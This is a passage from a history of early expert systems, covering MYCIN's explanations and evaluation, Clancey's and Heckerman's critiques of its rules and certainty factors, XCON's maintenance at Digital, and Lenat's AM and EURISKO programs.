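In a published consultation, MYCIN asks whether a patient called J. Smith is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times before answering:

1. MYCIN first prints rule 343, by which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. It then prints rule 395, by which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids.
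3. Finally it prints rule 543, the rule about corticosteroids and the cause of meningitis, and lists the conditions it has already established.

HOW questions follow the chain in the other direction. The doctor answers no to the original question and later asks how MYCIN concluded that the patient had not received steroids. MYCIN cites rule 395 and the number of the question that led to the conclusion.

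The trace shows that MYCIN inferred which drugs the patient takes from a general judgement about the patient's health, without asking about the drugs. A doctor who knows that J. Smith is on steroids can see which answer or rule to dispute. The trace is also faithful, because MYCIN prints the rules it used, whereas a neural network's description of its own reasoning may not match its calculations.

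The command WHY had only one meaning. MYCIN found the rule that needed the answer to its question and printed what the rule would conclude. Randall Davis, who developed this facility, pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other kinds of "why" question. It could not explain why a rule was correct, or why it had asked one question before another.

### Ten patients and eight judges

A blinded test of MYCIN's meningitis advice appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes how a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The cases included bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Counting the treatment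 the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, in random order and a standard format. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Source of the prescriptions | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
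|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, but the best faculty specialist was only two ratings behind. The statistical test showed only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, not that MYCIN was better than the best doctors. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases were few, but explained that each judge already had 100 prescriptions to assess. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

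The test is still good evidence that MYCIN could choose treatments about as well as specialists. The judges saw only the prescriptions, so the test did not assess MYCIN's explanations.

Hospitals did not adopt the program. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had described it as running in a research setting and awaiting further evaluation, and the 1979 study left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and what its legal implications were. Doctors also often had to spend half an hour typing answers to dozens of questions at a terminal, although much of the information was already in the patient's notes.

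Slatter's *Cognitive emulation in expert system design* cites MYCIN as a technical success that its intended users never accepted in daily work, and says designers learned from such failures not to rely on expert-level performance alone. MYCIN could also explain its reasoning, but this was not enough to win acceptance either. Because MYCIN had practical drawbacks as well, it is impossible to tell how much difference better explanations would have made.

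### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules, which forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. In April 1975 he wrote an essay asking why the rule was so hard to understand.

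Clancey built GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), he reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. The rules came from experts and MYCIN could already explain its reasoning, so passing that knowledge on to students had looked straightforward.

MYCIN's tetracycline rule contains only the child's age and the prohibition. It leaves out the reasons: the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, and people regard blackened teeth as a harm worth avoiding. A student who asked about the rule could get the rule itself or the goal it served, but not these reasons.

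The missing steps matter in unusual cases. If the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, discoloured teeth matter much less, and a doctor may have to break the rule. Clancey pointed out that people can break a rule deliberately because they understand its assumptions. MYCIN's rules leave out the assumptions that would give a reason to reconsider them. This weakens control as well as explanation, because people who know what a rule is for can better judge when it should not apply.

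The experts left out these steps because a doctor doesn't need to go through them for each patient. The connection between the drug and the teeth, for example, is always the same. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Michie reported from tests at Edinburgh that the more complex a skill is, the less of it experts can put into words. Asking experts for their rules may therefore produce an accurate record of what they do without the reasons for it.

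### Strategy in the order of the clauses

Clancey found more unstated knowledge in the order of the rules' conditions. Rule 535 concludes that certain bacteria may be causing a patient's meningitis if five conditions hold:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

In logic, the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference, but MYCIN checks them from first to last and drops the rule as soon as one fails. Because the condition about age comes before the one about alcoholism, MYCIN never uses this rule to ask whether a small child is an alcoholic. Whoever wrote the rule assumed that children are not alcoholics, but recorded this only in the order of the conditions. If an editor swapped the two, the rule would have the same logical meaning, but MYCIN would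 start asking doctors whether small children are alcoholics.

Together with similar conditions in other rules, the first three conditions make MYCIN follow a larger plan: establish that there is an infection, then that it is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and only then consider particular bacteria. Teachers of medicine recommend working from the general to the specific like this. No rule states the plan, and nothing in the knowledge base records that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Clancey could see the plan only after drawing a diagram of how the goals in the rules depended on each other.

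Other parts of the order are accidental. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers depend only on when somebody entered the rules. It may ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543. A student watching a consultation cannot tell which parts of the sequence reflect medical judgement, and GUIDON had no way to identify them either.

The certainty factors also combined different kinds of judgement. Several organisms can infect patients with burns, but one rule gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, partly because its infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics. The factor mixed how likely the organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss, and a doctor who saw only the number couldn't separate the two.

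### What NEOMYCIN made explicit

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support. Strategy determines what to consider next. Structure consists of relations such as "*E. coli* is a kind of bacterium" or "this cause is common". Support is the medical or social reason why a rule is correct. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger describe a version of MYCIN reorganised for teaching, which stated the strategy and structure explicitly.

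MYCIN already had a few meta-rules, or rules about using other rules. For pelvic abscesses, one meta-rule put rules that mention one group of bacteria ahead of rules that mention another. It was based on the principle of considering common causes first but did not contain that principle, so programmers would have had to write a similar meta-rule for every infection with different common causes.

NEOMYCIN's meta-rules mention no diseases. One is "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them", and it comes after the meta-rule for common causes. When the program is considering bacterial meningitis, it looks up which causes the knowledge base labels as unusual and investigates each one. Before asking about a low white blood cell count, it asks more broadly whether the patient is a compromised host, as an efficient physician would. A student can learn the strategy from such a program and apply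 it to a different disease.

Clancey also wrote an experimental program to supply some of the medical reasons. It related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to a standard sequence in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it explained that alcoholics may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which lets organisms into the lungs, and that they have weakened defences against infection. The reader still has to know that the organism normally lives in the throat and can travel in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

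Clancey argued that rewriting the diagnostic rules to include these steps would make diagnosis worse. Doctors usually can't observe the route an organism took, and often infer it from the diagnosis. They use the causal story to check a conclusion or to make sense of a surprising one, but they reach most conclusions by more direct associations. If this is right, a perfect record of how an expert system reached its answer would often be a poor explanation of why the answer is correct.

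Shortliffe and colleagues had claimed in 1976 that infectious disease experts could easily update and correct MYCIN's knowledge. But when Clancey reorganised the rules, he needed many hours with the people who wrote them to work out what they were meant to do. He thought a physician new to MYCIN would have great difficulty changing its table for interpreting protein levels in spinal fluid without first being told why the table was correct. Maintenance became a much larger problem in XCON, which had thousands of rules.

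### The independence assumption

In 1976, some members of the MYCIN group doubted that people could add rules one at a time. Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules, and he gave many minor clues factors of 0.2 or less, which were too small to count alone but could add up. Clancey objected by email that nobody can weigh a clue without knowing what the other clues are. He argued that a doctor who saw a strange combination of facts would want to know how it came about, and would not just add up the numbers. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without harming Yu's system, which struck her as "somewhat fragile". Yu replied that he had separated the clues because he believed they were independent.

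David Heckerman, also at Stanford, later worked out what the formula required. Earlier medical programs had used a simple form of probability theory that assumes that, once the disease is known, knowing one symptom doesn't help predict another. This is often false, and the designers of certainty factors had hoped to avoid such assumptions.

MYCIN's designers had defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt about a hypothesis that the evidence removes, and a negative factor as the share of existing belief that it removes. Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that this definition conflicts with the way MYCIN combines the factors. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.4, and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. The definition gives a final probability of 0.41 if the favourable evidence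 comes first and 0.76 if it comes second. MYCIN's formula gives the same answer in either order, so the numbers that experts supplied by following the definition did not have the meaning the formula requires.

Heckerman proposed a different interpretation of certainty factors, which he also sets out in a later encyclopedia article, *The Certainty-Factor Model*. For each piece of evidence, let λ be the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that favours the hypothesis has λ greater than 1, and its certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to λ = 2.5 and λ = 2. Multiplying these gives λ = 5, and 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, the same result as MYCIN's formula.

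But multiplying the two values is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The older programs assumed independence for each possible disease, whereas MYCIN's formula also requires it for "any disease but this one", which groups together many diseases with different symptoms. Heckerman calls this condition "essentially impossible to satisfy" when there are more than two possible diseases. The designers had replaced an assumption they considered unrealistic with a stronger one, and they had not noticed because the rules did not state it.

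One of his examples is a set of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people have died at Chernobyl. If each report had a factor of 0.5, three would give 0.875. The formula gives the same total even if all three reports come from a single telephone interview, in which case the second and third should add almost nothing.

Alternative causes are harder to handle with certainty factors. A burglar alarm suggests a burglary, but if the radio reports an earthquake that could have set off the alarm, a burglary becomes less likely. Certainty factors produce the opposite result, because the earthquake strengthens the belief that the alarm is sounding, which strengthens the belief in a burglary. An engineer could add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, but this rule would lower the belief in a burglary even when nobody has heard an alarm. To fix the problem accurately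 within the model, the engineer would have to write a separate rule for every combination of observations.

MYCIN's developers had dealt with some of these cases by hand. A certain rash suggests one type of meningitis, but leukaemia can cause the same rash, so the rule applies only if the patient does not have leukaemia. This works if the person writing the rule thinks of the alternative, and each new alternative may need another condition.

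The flaw seems to have done little harm to MYCIN's prescriptions. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten evaluation cases after rounding all the certainty factors. When they rounded to the nearest 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, ±0.5 and ±1, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. The retrospective suggests that the treatment changed in fewer cases because one drug often covers many organisms. The experiment suggests that MYCIN could tolerate imprecise numbers, but it did not test what happens when clues overlap. A program that had to name a single organism would also have had less room for error.

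In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommended belief networks instead. The designer of a belief network links facts that directly affect each other and supplies probabilities for the links. The program can then lower the probability of a burglary when it is told of the earthquake, but only if the alarm has sounded. Belief networks also contain independence assumptions, but people can find them by looking for missing links. Shortliffe had written MYCIN, so his support for belief networks makes it difficult to dismiss the problem as one of badly written rules.

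### What the better rules left unstated

NEOMYCIN answered much of Clancey's criticism about strategy. It separated the general plan from the medical facts, so people could read, teach and criticise the plan. But some of the plan was still implicit. The order of NEOMYCIN's meta-rules made the program consider alternatives at the same level before going into more detail, but no rule stated this preference. Some other meta-rules were in an arbitrary order because the group had no theory of what the order should be. Adding rules to govern the meta-rules would raise the same question about those rules.

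The reasons for the medical rules are even harder to state in full. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can stop at discoloured teeth or go on to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey saw that where to stop depends on what the listener already knows and wants to do, which fits Rosenberg's account of comprehension. By 1993 Clancey was saying much the same about "glass box" design, the ideal of a program that people can see into. He now described transparency as a relation between the design and the practices of a community, and no longer as a property of the program.

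He had also come to think that making everything explicit has a drawback. NEOMYCIN had a rule to ask general questions before specific ones. Its designers could have replaced this with the exact conditions in which doctors do so, for example when they are in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. But the program would need information about how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. Without it, the program would fail to apply the rule in cases where the rule would have helped.

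Clancey concluded that students need to learn how such a model relates to the medical practice it leaves out, including why doctors classify diseases at all, how they settle disagreements, and when the standard classification misleads them. In 1975 he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought a better title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". He also thought he should have started by giving students the program and challenging them to find patients it would get wrong and to explain why.

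## XCON and the cost of changing thousands of rules

MYCIN remained a research program, so nobody had to keep its few hundred rules correct for years while the facts behind them changed. Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, had to do this with R1, later called XCON, which the company used regularly from January 1980. Its history is a good test of whether people can add and correct readable rules one at a time.

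John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, the critic of the logicists) wrote the first version of XCON. One of the two main lessons he drew in *R1* (1980) was that an expert system is "quite easy" to refine and extend if it consists of production rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

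### Configuring a computer

Digital let its customers choose from a long list of parts, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. For each order, somebody had to add any missing parts and draw diagrams showing technicians how to arrange about 90 components. As McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981), Digital had tried several times to write a program for this job and failed each time.

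Many of the constraints were very specific. Circuit boards plugged into frames called backplanes, which had either four or nine slots. A box held five four-slot backplanes, and a nine-slot backplane could usually replace two of them. But all the boards in a backplane had to draw on the same voltage regulator. One regulator powered the first two positions and another powered the rest, so a nine-slot backplane could not replace the second and third.

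A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. McDermott had expected the program to propose arrangements, test them and back out of the bad ones. But if the rules were detailed enough, the program could recognise an acceptable next step each time and never had to undo one.

### Match, choose, fire

McDermott wrote R1 in OPS4, a language for production rules, and in 1980 rewrote it in OPS5, the successor to OPS4. Both languages keep the current facts in a working memory and match the rules against them on every cycle, as the engine that ran the lamp rules did. When several rules match, a step called conflict resolution chooses one. That rule fires, usually adding, changing or deleting facts.

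R1 relied heavily on specificity to choose which rule to fire. If one rule matched all the facts that another did and at least one more, R1 fired the more specific rule, on the assumption that its author had written it for that special situation. Production systems can also give priority to rules that use the newest facts and avoid firing a rule twice on the same facts, as the University of Hamburg's *Pattern-directed Inference Systems* explains.

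Three invented rules show what can go wrong:

1. If a disk drive is waiting and a cabinet has space, put the drive in the cabinet.
2. If a drive is in a cabinet and has no cable, add a cable.
3. If a drive has a cable, draw it on the diagram.

The first three rules work well until Digital starts selling a drive too heavy for a cabinet. An engineer adds a fourth rule: if a disk drive is waiting, a cabinet has space, and the drive is heavy, then stand the drive on the floor. Now a heavy drive arrives.

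| Cycle | With three rules | With the fourth rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1 fires, and the drive goes in the cabinet | Rules 1 and 4 match; rule 4 is more specific, so it fires, and the drive goes on the floor |
| 2 | Rule 2 fires and adds a cable | No rule matches |
| 3 | Rule 3 fires and draws the drive | |

The engineer overrode rule 1 for heavy drives, as intended. Rule 2 is unchanged, but it no longer works for heavy drives because it applies only to drives in cabinets. As a result, the drive is missing from the factory's diagram, and its cable is missing from the order.

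The program also gives no warning when a rule is missing. McDermott took the absence of any matching rule in a subtask to mean that "all that can be done has been done", and in the 1980 rewrite he removed about 100 rules that tested whether a goal had been achieved. His assumption holds as long as the rules cover every case. In the example, a case is missing, so the program stops just as it would if it had finished the job.

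An engineer can fix this by making rule 2 apply to any drive that has been placed. The change takes a minute once the engineer knows that rule 2 depends on a phrase that rule 1 writes into working memory. But neither rule refers to the other, so the engineer has to find the connection among thousands of rules.

### From 250 rules to more than 6,000

The program grew quickly, apart from the rewrite in 1980:

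| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott demonstrated a prototype that handled simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | He had added special cases that experts noticed in its mistakes |
| June 1980 | about 500 | He and three colleagues had rewritten it in OPS5 |
| December 1980 | about 850 | The program had several new capabilities and many corrections |
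| 1987 | 6,200 | It had been in use for seven years |

Published rule counts differ. In his 1980 report, McDermott wrote that he had extracted 480 rules from the experts, but in a conference paper also called *R1* (McDermott 1980), he gave 772 for the program. The smaller number probably leaves out housekeeping rules, such as those that looked up components. In 1992 other researchers put the system above 10,000 rules, citing Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989). That article covers a group of configuration systems, so the figure may include rules from systems other than XCON.

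Soloway and colleagues estimated that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 a week. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites a Digital estimate of 40 to 50 per cent, but for "product knowledge", which is not quite the same as rules.

XCON took little work to develop at first. The prototype took three months of one person's work, and the program was ready for regular use after less than a person-year. In 1980 Digital set up a group of 12 people: a manager, three to collect data about components, five to maintain and develop the program, and three to fit it into the company's work.

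In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easily fixed. At least 38 orders, or 76 per cent, were free of mistakes, just above the 75 per cent that McDermott had promised. Ten of the mistakes were at a level of detail that the human configurers never worked out. People at Digital then expected that the program would soon get at least 90 per cent of orders right, but between May and December 1980 its users filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders.

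The reports, which covered 40 per cent of orders, fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and false alarms. Wrong and missing rules therefore affected about 16 per cent of orders.

Later figures look better but are second-hand. Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, report 80,000 orders by 1986, accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and estimated savings of $25 million a year. The notes also mention expensive rewriting to get the system working again, whereas Soloway and colleagues say it still worked well when Digital set out to replace it.

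### Why readable rules were hard to change

Frans Coenen wrote in 1992 that people had assumed they could maintain systems like XCON by adding or replacing elements, but that this simplicity "proved to be illusory" in XCON's case (quoted in Ajit, 2008, *Constraint Capture and Maintenance in engineering design*). Maintenance was difficult partly because the rules contained instructions about sequence as well as facts about computers.

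McDermott published an English translation of one rule, which deals with a circuit board for connecting terminals. Only two of its eight conditions describe the hardware. The board must be of this type, and a suitable backplane must have enough free slots. The other six describe the program's progress. It must be placing boards, have selected this one and not yet have assigned it panel space. It must also already have values for the number of slots the board needs, the electrical load on the backplane and the backplane's position. If all eight conditions hold, the rule starts another subtask to check the panel space, but does not itself place the board.

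A reader can understand every word of this rule and still not know when it will fire, because other rules have to create the right situation first. Clancey had found medical strategy hidden in the order of MYCIN's conditions, and in XCON much of the strategy was in the conditions themselves. Of the 480 rules that McDermott extracted, 96 determined when to begin a subtask, which at least made that part of the plan explicit. But he had also grouped the rules by subtask so that each could assume certain things about the state of the work. This made the rules shorter, but the people writing them had to remember those assumptions.

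The problem seems to have begun early. In the 1980 rewrite, McDermott and his colleagues cut about 150 of the 750 rules by removing redundancy, finding more general rules and simplifying the program's strategy. He concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece was likely to make the rules "convoluted" and harder for people to understand, and he expected to need more than one rewrite. He had written most of the rules himself, so the problem could arise even without many authors.

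Having more people write the rules created other difficulties. The five people who took them over ranged from near-novices to experienced programmers, and each needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5. Wright and colleagues report that Digital's product knowledge eventually became too complex for one person to maintain, so the company divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise. Minsky had predicted in 1967 that no single programmer would understand a program that several people had patched. Specialisation makes such a program manageable if changes stay within a module, but a maintainer who knows disk drives may not know which facts about them the cabinet rules use.

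The products also kept changing. In 1981 the group began to extend the program to Digital's PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components as the VAX and less specific constraints. A change in the hardware could also make an old rule wrong. If Digital had redesigned the box so that one regulator powered all five positions, the ban on putting a large backplane in the second and third positions would have lost its purpose. But if the rule gave the ban without explaining it, as MYCIN's tetracycline rule did, an engineer reading it would have had no reason to connect it with the power supply.

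### RIME

Digital responded with RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". Soloway and colleagues call it a new rule-based language. In *RIME* (Bachant, 1988), Judith Bachant, one of Soloway's two co-authors, calls it a programming methodology. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the language makes programmers organise their rules in a particular way.

RIME divides a task into "problem spaces", each covering one kind of work, and sorts the rules in each space by their role. Some rules propose an action, others reject proposals or choose between them, and others carry out the chosen action. An engineer can therefore see which rules decide what happens next without working it out from the number of conditions in each rule.

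In the disk drive example, one rule would propose putting the drive in the cabinet, another would propose the floor, and a third would choose the floor for heavy drives. Because the choice would be explicit, nobody could accidentally override a rule by adding a condition to another one. But the cable would still be missing, because the rule for cables would still mention only cabinets. Explicit control removes one cause of unexpected effects, but rules still depend on shared facts, though that dependence may be easier to find.

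Other researchers made a similar diagnosis. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* proposes replacing implicit conflict resolution with explicit control to make rules more predictable. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, described an OPS5 program that turned astronomers' proposals into detailed scheduling parameters. They could choose only between OPS5's two built-in conflict resolution strategies, and their rules affected one another through shared data. They found that grouping the rules by goal gave them workable control. R1 had such groups from the start, so grouping may be enough for a smaller program but not for one with thousands of rules.

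The evidence that RIME itself helped is limited. Soloway and colleagues assessed XCON's successor while programmers were still writing it, so they could judge whether it was likely to be easier to maintain, but not whether it stayed that way after years of changes. Bachant was also cautious, presenting RIME as a step towards a tool that would help people add knowledge to such systems. The best evidence would compare how long similar changes took, and how many caused new faults, before and after the restructuring.

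Bachant wrote that she needed this groundwork because people's understanding of XCON's task, though good enough for the program to do it daily, "appears incomplete" to anyone planning to build such a tool. Newell and Simon had treated a working program as a theory. But after eight years of regular use, and with thousands of explicit rules, Digital still lacked a general account of how XCON did its job, let alone of intelligence.

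### Trouble with rules and trouble with software

Many of XCON's problems would have occurred in any programming language. About a fifth of orders reached the factory incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made the program less useful. His plant assembled whatever it could from an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so it could not use a diagram that included the added parts. McDermott was shocked, because adding missing parts had been a main reason for building the program. The rules worked as he intended, but he had misunderstood what the factory needed.

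The repair supports his claim that rules are easy to extend. He and two people at Digital made the program configure each incomplete order a second time without adding parts. This took less than a month of one person's work and about 50 new rules, with almost no change to the old ones. Another 100 rules let customers impose special requirements. When a requirement became relevant, these rules changed the facts in working memory, and the ordinary rules then continued.

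The rules did not cause the rate of change either. AT&T, the American telephone company, built a configuration program called PROSE for its switching and transmission equipment. Wright and colleagues, who developed it, found that some of those products changed almost as fast as Digital's. PROSE describes each product mainly by its parts and their permitted combinations. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack share, so the number of one kind can be at most seven minus the number of the other. This limit applies whichever step the program has reached. The language can also detect many contradictions before anyone uses the program, much as a compiler catches a number used in place of a word.

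Wright and colleagues say that this made maintenance "clean and straightforward", and that product experts could understand the descriptions with a little help. They were assessing their own program, and its first product allowed perhaps 100,000 configurations or somewhat more, far fewer than a list of 420 VAX components allows. But like XCON, PROSE consisted largely of explicit, readable statements about products that changed quickly. The comparison suggests that much of XCON's extra trouble came from mixing facts about the products with instructions for what to do next.

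An ordinary program can have this problem too, if its routines communicate through shared data and programmers add exceptions for years. Digital had no well-organised conventional program to use instead, because its earlier attempts had failed. McDermott thought they had failed because experts could state much of what they knew only after seeing the program make a mistake. A language that let him add a rule after each mistake suited the way experts recalled their knowledge, even though the program became harder to understand.

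Digital's engineers changed thousands of XCON's rules every year and the system kept working. In practice, then, it was not impenetrable, unlike the large systems Weizenbaum had described, which nobody dared to change substantially. The engineers could find a fault, classify it and assign it to someone. Each rule was readable, but changing one still took considerable work because an engineer had to know which other rules depended on it. McDermott also worried that Digital's managers thought of XCON as a program they could eventually finish. He compared it to a human expert, who goes on making occasional mistakes, and wondered whether a large company would be "emotionally prepared" to rely on such a system.

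## AM, EURISKO and Cyc

Digital's engineers had to write and correct all of XCON's rules themselves. Douglas Lenat, who completed his doctorate at Stanford in 1976, wanted programs that would extend their own knowledge, and he gave each of his three main projects more room to do so than the last. AM used fixed heuristics to invent mathematical concepts, and EURISKO could also change its heuristics. Lenat expected Cyc to learn almost anything once people had taught it enough common sense. It eventually held about 30 million assertions, nearly 5,000 times the number of rules XCON had in 1987.

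### One deletion in a Lisp program

According to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 history of Lenat's work, AM (Automated Mathematician) started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics. Each concept was a record with up to 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples and generalisations. AM kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and scored each one based on the reasons for doing it. It took the highest-scoring task and looked for heuristics that applied, which could fill a slot, create a new concept or add more tasks.

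AM's definitions were small programs in Lisp, which stores programs in the same form as data. AM could therefore make a new concept by changing an old definition and running the result. Suppose it has this test for whether two lists are equal, simplified here into English:

1. If either list is empty, answer yes if both are empty and no if only one is.
2. Otherwise, answer yes only if (a) the two first items are the same and (b) the rest of the two lists pass this same test.

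AM tries the test on various pairs of lists, and the result is nearly always no. When a concept has very few examples, one of AM's heuristics is to try a slightly less restrictive version, which might be more interesting. So AM deletes condition (a). Given "cat, dog, hen" and "red, blue, green", the new program removes one item at a time from each list. Both lists run out together, so it returns yes. Given "cat, dog" and "red, blue, green", it returns no, because one list runs out first. The program now tests whether two lists have the same length, which brings AM close to the idea of a number.

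If AM deletes condition (b) instead, it gets a test for whether two lists begin with the same item. Lenat recorded "same length" as a good result of loosening equality and "same first element" as a bad one. The heuristic did not determine which condition to delete, so AM needed other heuristics to judge which new concepts were worth pursuing.

AM arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lenat regularly interrupted it to look at its results. When he recognised one concept as the primes, he gave it that name. Until then it had only a label such as "concept 421". The knowledge that mathematicians cared about this concept therefore came from Lenat.

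Eventually AM ran out of promising tasks, went back to elementary arithmetic and stopped with a warning that nothing on its list had a priority over 200. Lenat estimated that about two dozen heuristics contributed to each discovery and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. These estimates imply roughly as many discoveries as heuristics, and AM could not create more heuristics.

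### What the thesis left out

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as a case study of research in which a program performs impressively but its techniques remain "somewhat obscure". They argued, as Liu summarises it, that Lenat's published account did not match the program. Lenat had described a very simple procedure for choosing the next task, which implied that the heuristics deserved the credit for the discoveries. The real procedure was probably more complicated. Some of the published heuristics were also too vague to program. Under one, a certain kind of conjecture was interesting if it was "frequently used", with no definition of how often that was. Lenat had not published his code, so readers could not look it up.

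Lenat and John Seely Brown replied the same year in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They dismissed some of the criticism as misreading, but admitted that the thesis contained real inconsistencies and that Lenat should have provided the code. Phrases such as "not very often" had stood for short pieces of Lisp, and the English versions left out many exceptions.

More importantly, Lenat and Brown admitted that AM's success depended on how well Lisp suits elementary mathematics. Many ideas in elementary mathematics have short definitions in Lisp, so a small change to one useful definition often produces another. This was an exception to McCarthy's complaint that small changes to code rarely do anything interesting. When Lenat tried the same kinds of change on heuristics, the results were nearly always useless. Lenat and Brown added that they "did not perceive until writing this paper" how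 much mathematical knowledge was already in the code for simple notions such as similarity.

Lenat had written AM's rules, watched the program run and described it in a thesis, yet he took about eight years to identify a main reason for its success. This is strong evidence against the idea that people understand a system because they wrote its rules. Experiments might have helped him find the reason sooner. For instance, he could have replaced some heuristics with random choices to see whether AM still reached the primes. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done such follow-up work. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

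### Heuristics that alter heuristics

Lenat designed EURISKO to overcome AM's main limitation. He wrote its heuristics in a new language that divided them into slots, much like AM's concepts, so the program could alter one slot at a time and still have a usable rule. One of his records from this period looks roughly like this:

- **If:** a test is rarely true.
- **Then:** add the task of generalising it, reduce its worth by 10 per cent, halve the worth of its narrower versions and raise the worth of its generalisations by 20 per cent.
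- **Narrower version:** the same rule, for tests about sets only.
- **Worth:** 600.

EURISKO was more likely to use a heuristic with a high worth. It also recorded who or what had created each heuristic. At first the creator was always Lenat, but later it was often another heuristic, which gained worth when the heuristic it had created did well.

Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* described heuristics as "compiled hindsight". EURISKO could apply what it had learned in one field to another without an explanation of why it was true. While designing computer chips, it found that symmetrical designs did well. Later it made its fleets for a space-battle game symmetrical and gave the chip designs as the reason. A person could read this explanation and still not know whether symmetry helped a fleet.

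### The fleet tournament

The game was Traveller. The tournament, held over the July 4 weekend in 1981, gave each player a trillion imaginary credits to build up to 100 ships. Players had to choose about 50 features for each ship. Lenat programmed the rules into EURISKO, which fought simulated battles at night. Each morning he deleted new heuristics he thought were bad and added some of his own. After about 1,300 hours of computing, he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40 per cent.

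One heuristic EURISKO found was that the best choice is usually near, but not at, an extreme. EURISKO entered 96 ships, 75 of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. A typical opponent had about 20 large ships. In each round of combat, EURISKO lost about 15 ships and the opponent lost about five, so after four rounds the opponent would have had none left and EURISKO would have had 36. Most opponents worked this out and resigned within minutes.

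The last opponent had a very similar fleet, so a person could find the design too. But his fleet had no ship like EURISKO's small, agile one, which was almost impossible to hit. Lenat pointed out that whenever he was losing, he could leave this ship in the front line, withdraw the others for repairs and start the battle again. The opponent surrendered. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the new ones only a week before the tournament, but Lenat won again.

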